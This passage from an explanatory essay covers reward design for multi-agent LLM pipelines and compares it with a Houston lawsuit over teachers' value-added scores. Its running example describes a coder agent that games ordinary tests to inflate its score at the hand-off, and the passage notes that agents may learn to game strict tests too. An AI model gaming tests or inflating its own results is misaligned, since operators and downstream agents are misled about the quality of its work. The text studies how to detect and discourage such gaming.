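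The standard of proof should depend on how the evaluator uses the score. An evaluator who cuts X's reward for cheating is accusing X, and needs evidence about X. A reasonable doubt should be enough to reject X's score as A's baseline, because that decision doesn't involve accusing anyone. Washington required confirmed cheating for both decisions.

### What a fair challenge requires

A person or agent that loses credit because of a doubtful score also needs a way to challenge it. A lawsuit in Houston, Texas, shows what that involves. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a value-added program owned by the software company SAS. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers whose value-added scores it defined as ineffective.

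Nine teachers and their union argued that this violated their constitutional right to due process. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found their claim about unfair procedures strong enough to proceed. Under the precedents it applied, a teacher facing dismissal must receive enough detail to show any error, the names and testimony of opposing witnesses, and a meaningful hearing within a reasonable time. The people deciding must have some academic expertise and appear impartial.

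Houston's teachers did not have enough information to show an error in their scores. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had much more access than an ordinary teacher but still could not reproduce them. The court compared the case to one in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers could not have their urine samples tested independently because the samples had been destroyed, and an appeal court overturned their dismissals.

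The district had told the teachers that correcting one teacher's score meant running the analysis again for everyone, which could change every other teacher's score. The court concluded that a teacher could not verify her score without the data behind all the others. If a district could not explain its scores without revealing trade secrets, the remedy was to stop using the scores for such decisions. The court did not order SAS to publish its code.

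The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. The court held that governments may use "blunt tools". The ruling therefore supports a right to check the calculation but does not require the method to be a good measure of teaching.

The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the teachers' national union. Education Week reported that unions had filed more than a dozen similar lawsuits around the country at about the same time.

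Access to the formula and data would not be enough to expose a gamed baseline. If someone had altered the fourth-grade answers of Wysocki's pupils, she could have repeated the district's calculation correctly and got the same wrong score. To detect the change, she would have needed evidence from outside the calculation, such as the original answer sheets or a fresh test of the children.

A's operator needs a saved copy of each program as X delivered it and an independent strict test. If the evaluation compares reviewers, A's operator also needs the other reviewers' data. Someone other than X's operator should make the decision before the score affects A's training or assignments.

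### Paying for a stage's own result, the final result or both

A better reward can remove some of the reason to cheat. Suppose X could write honest programs that pass 60 percent of both the ordinary and the strict tests, and that A would improve them to 65. The table compares X's reward for gaming with its reward for honest work:

| What determines X's reward | Gaming | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
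| Its own ordinary score | 90 | 60 |
| The final strict score | 55 | 65 |
| Its own ordinary score plus the final strict score | 145 | 125 |
| Its own strict score plus the final strict score | 105 | 125 |

Rewarding X for its own ordinary score teaches it to cheat. Honest work earns a higher reward if only the final result counts, provided X cannot game the final test. Combining the two scores restores the incentive to cheat, because gaming raises X's score at the hand-off by 30 points and lowers the final result by only 10.

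*Stronger-MAS* (2025) uses a reward of this combined form:

agent's reward = α × team result + agent's own result

Here α (alpha) is the weight on the team's result. In the example, honest work earns a higher reward only if α is above 3. The team's result needs more weight when an agent can more easily inflate its own. In a simple version of *Stronger-MAS*, the agent's own reward depends only on whether its output has the required format, which leaves little to fake but also reveals little about the quality of its work. In one of Li and colleagues' training methods, agents assess themselves and one another, but these assessments can adjust the reward only within fixed limits, so an agent can gain only so much from a false one.

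Relying only on the final result also has drawbacks, because each agent's reward then depends on the luck of all the others. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, an estimate of each agent's own contribution was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward in teams of three, and 0.09 times as noisy in teams of nine. An agent can also do little and collect the reward for its teammates' work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of reward methods, notes that at least one shared-reward method does not directly address this problem. Shapley values could give each agent a fairer share, but an exact calculation for nine agents must consider 512 combinations.

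A shared reward sometimes works well despite these problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites experiments in the video game StarCraft in which agents trained only on a team reward did as well as those trained with more complicated methods of assigning credit. Few methods for teams of language models give every agent the same unmodified reward. Some train only the planner, and others estimate each agent's contribution. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay.

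Splitting the reward badly can be worse than not splitting it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tested a cooking task in which one agent supplied another. The agents cooperated when both received credit for an intermediate step, but the average return fell by about 65 points, to 0.4, when only the agent that performed the step received credit. The experiment involved only two agents, but it shows how an upstream stage can stop doing useful work if all the credit goes to the next stage.

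In the two-coder example, rewarding strict test results at both the hand-off and the end gives X feedback on its own work without reinforcing its current hack. But training would then push X to look for weaknesses in the strict test too. Hu and colleagues kept their strict evaluator out of the reward and used it only for auditing. Anyone who moves a strict test into the reward needs another test, which the agents have never trained on, to check whether they have learned to game the first.
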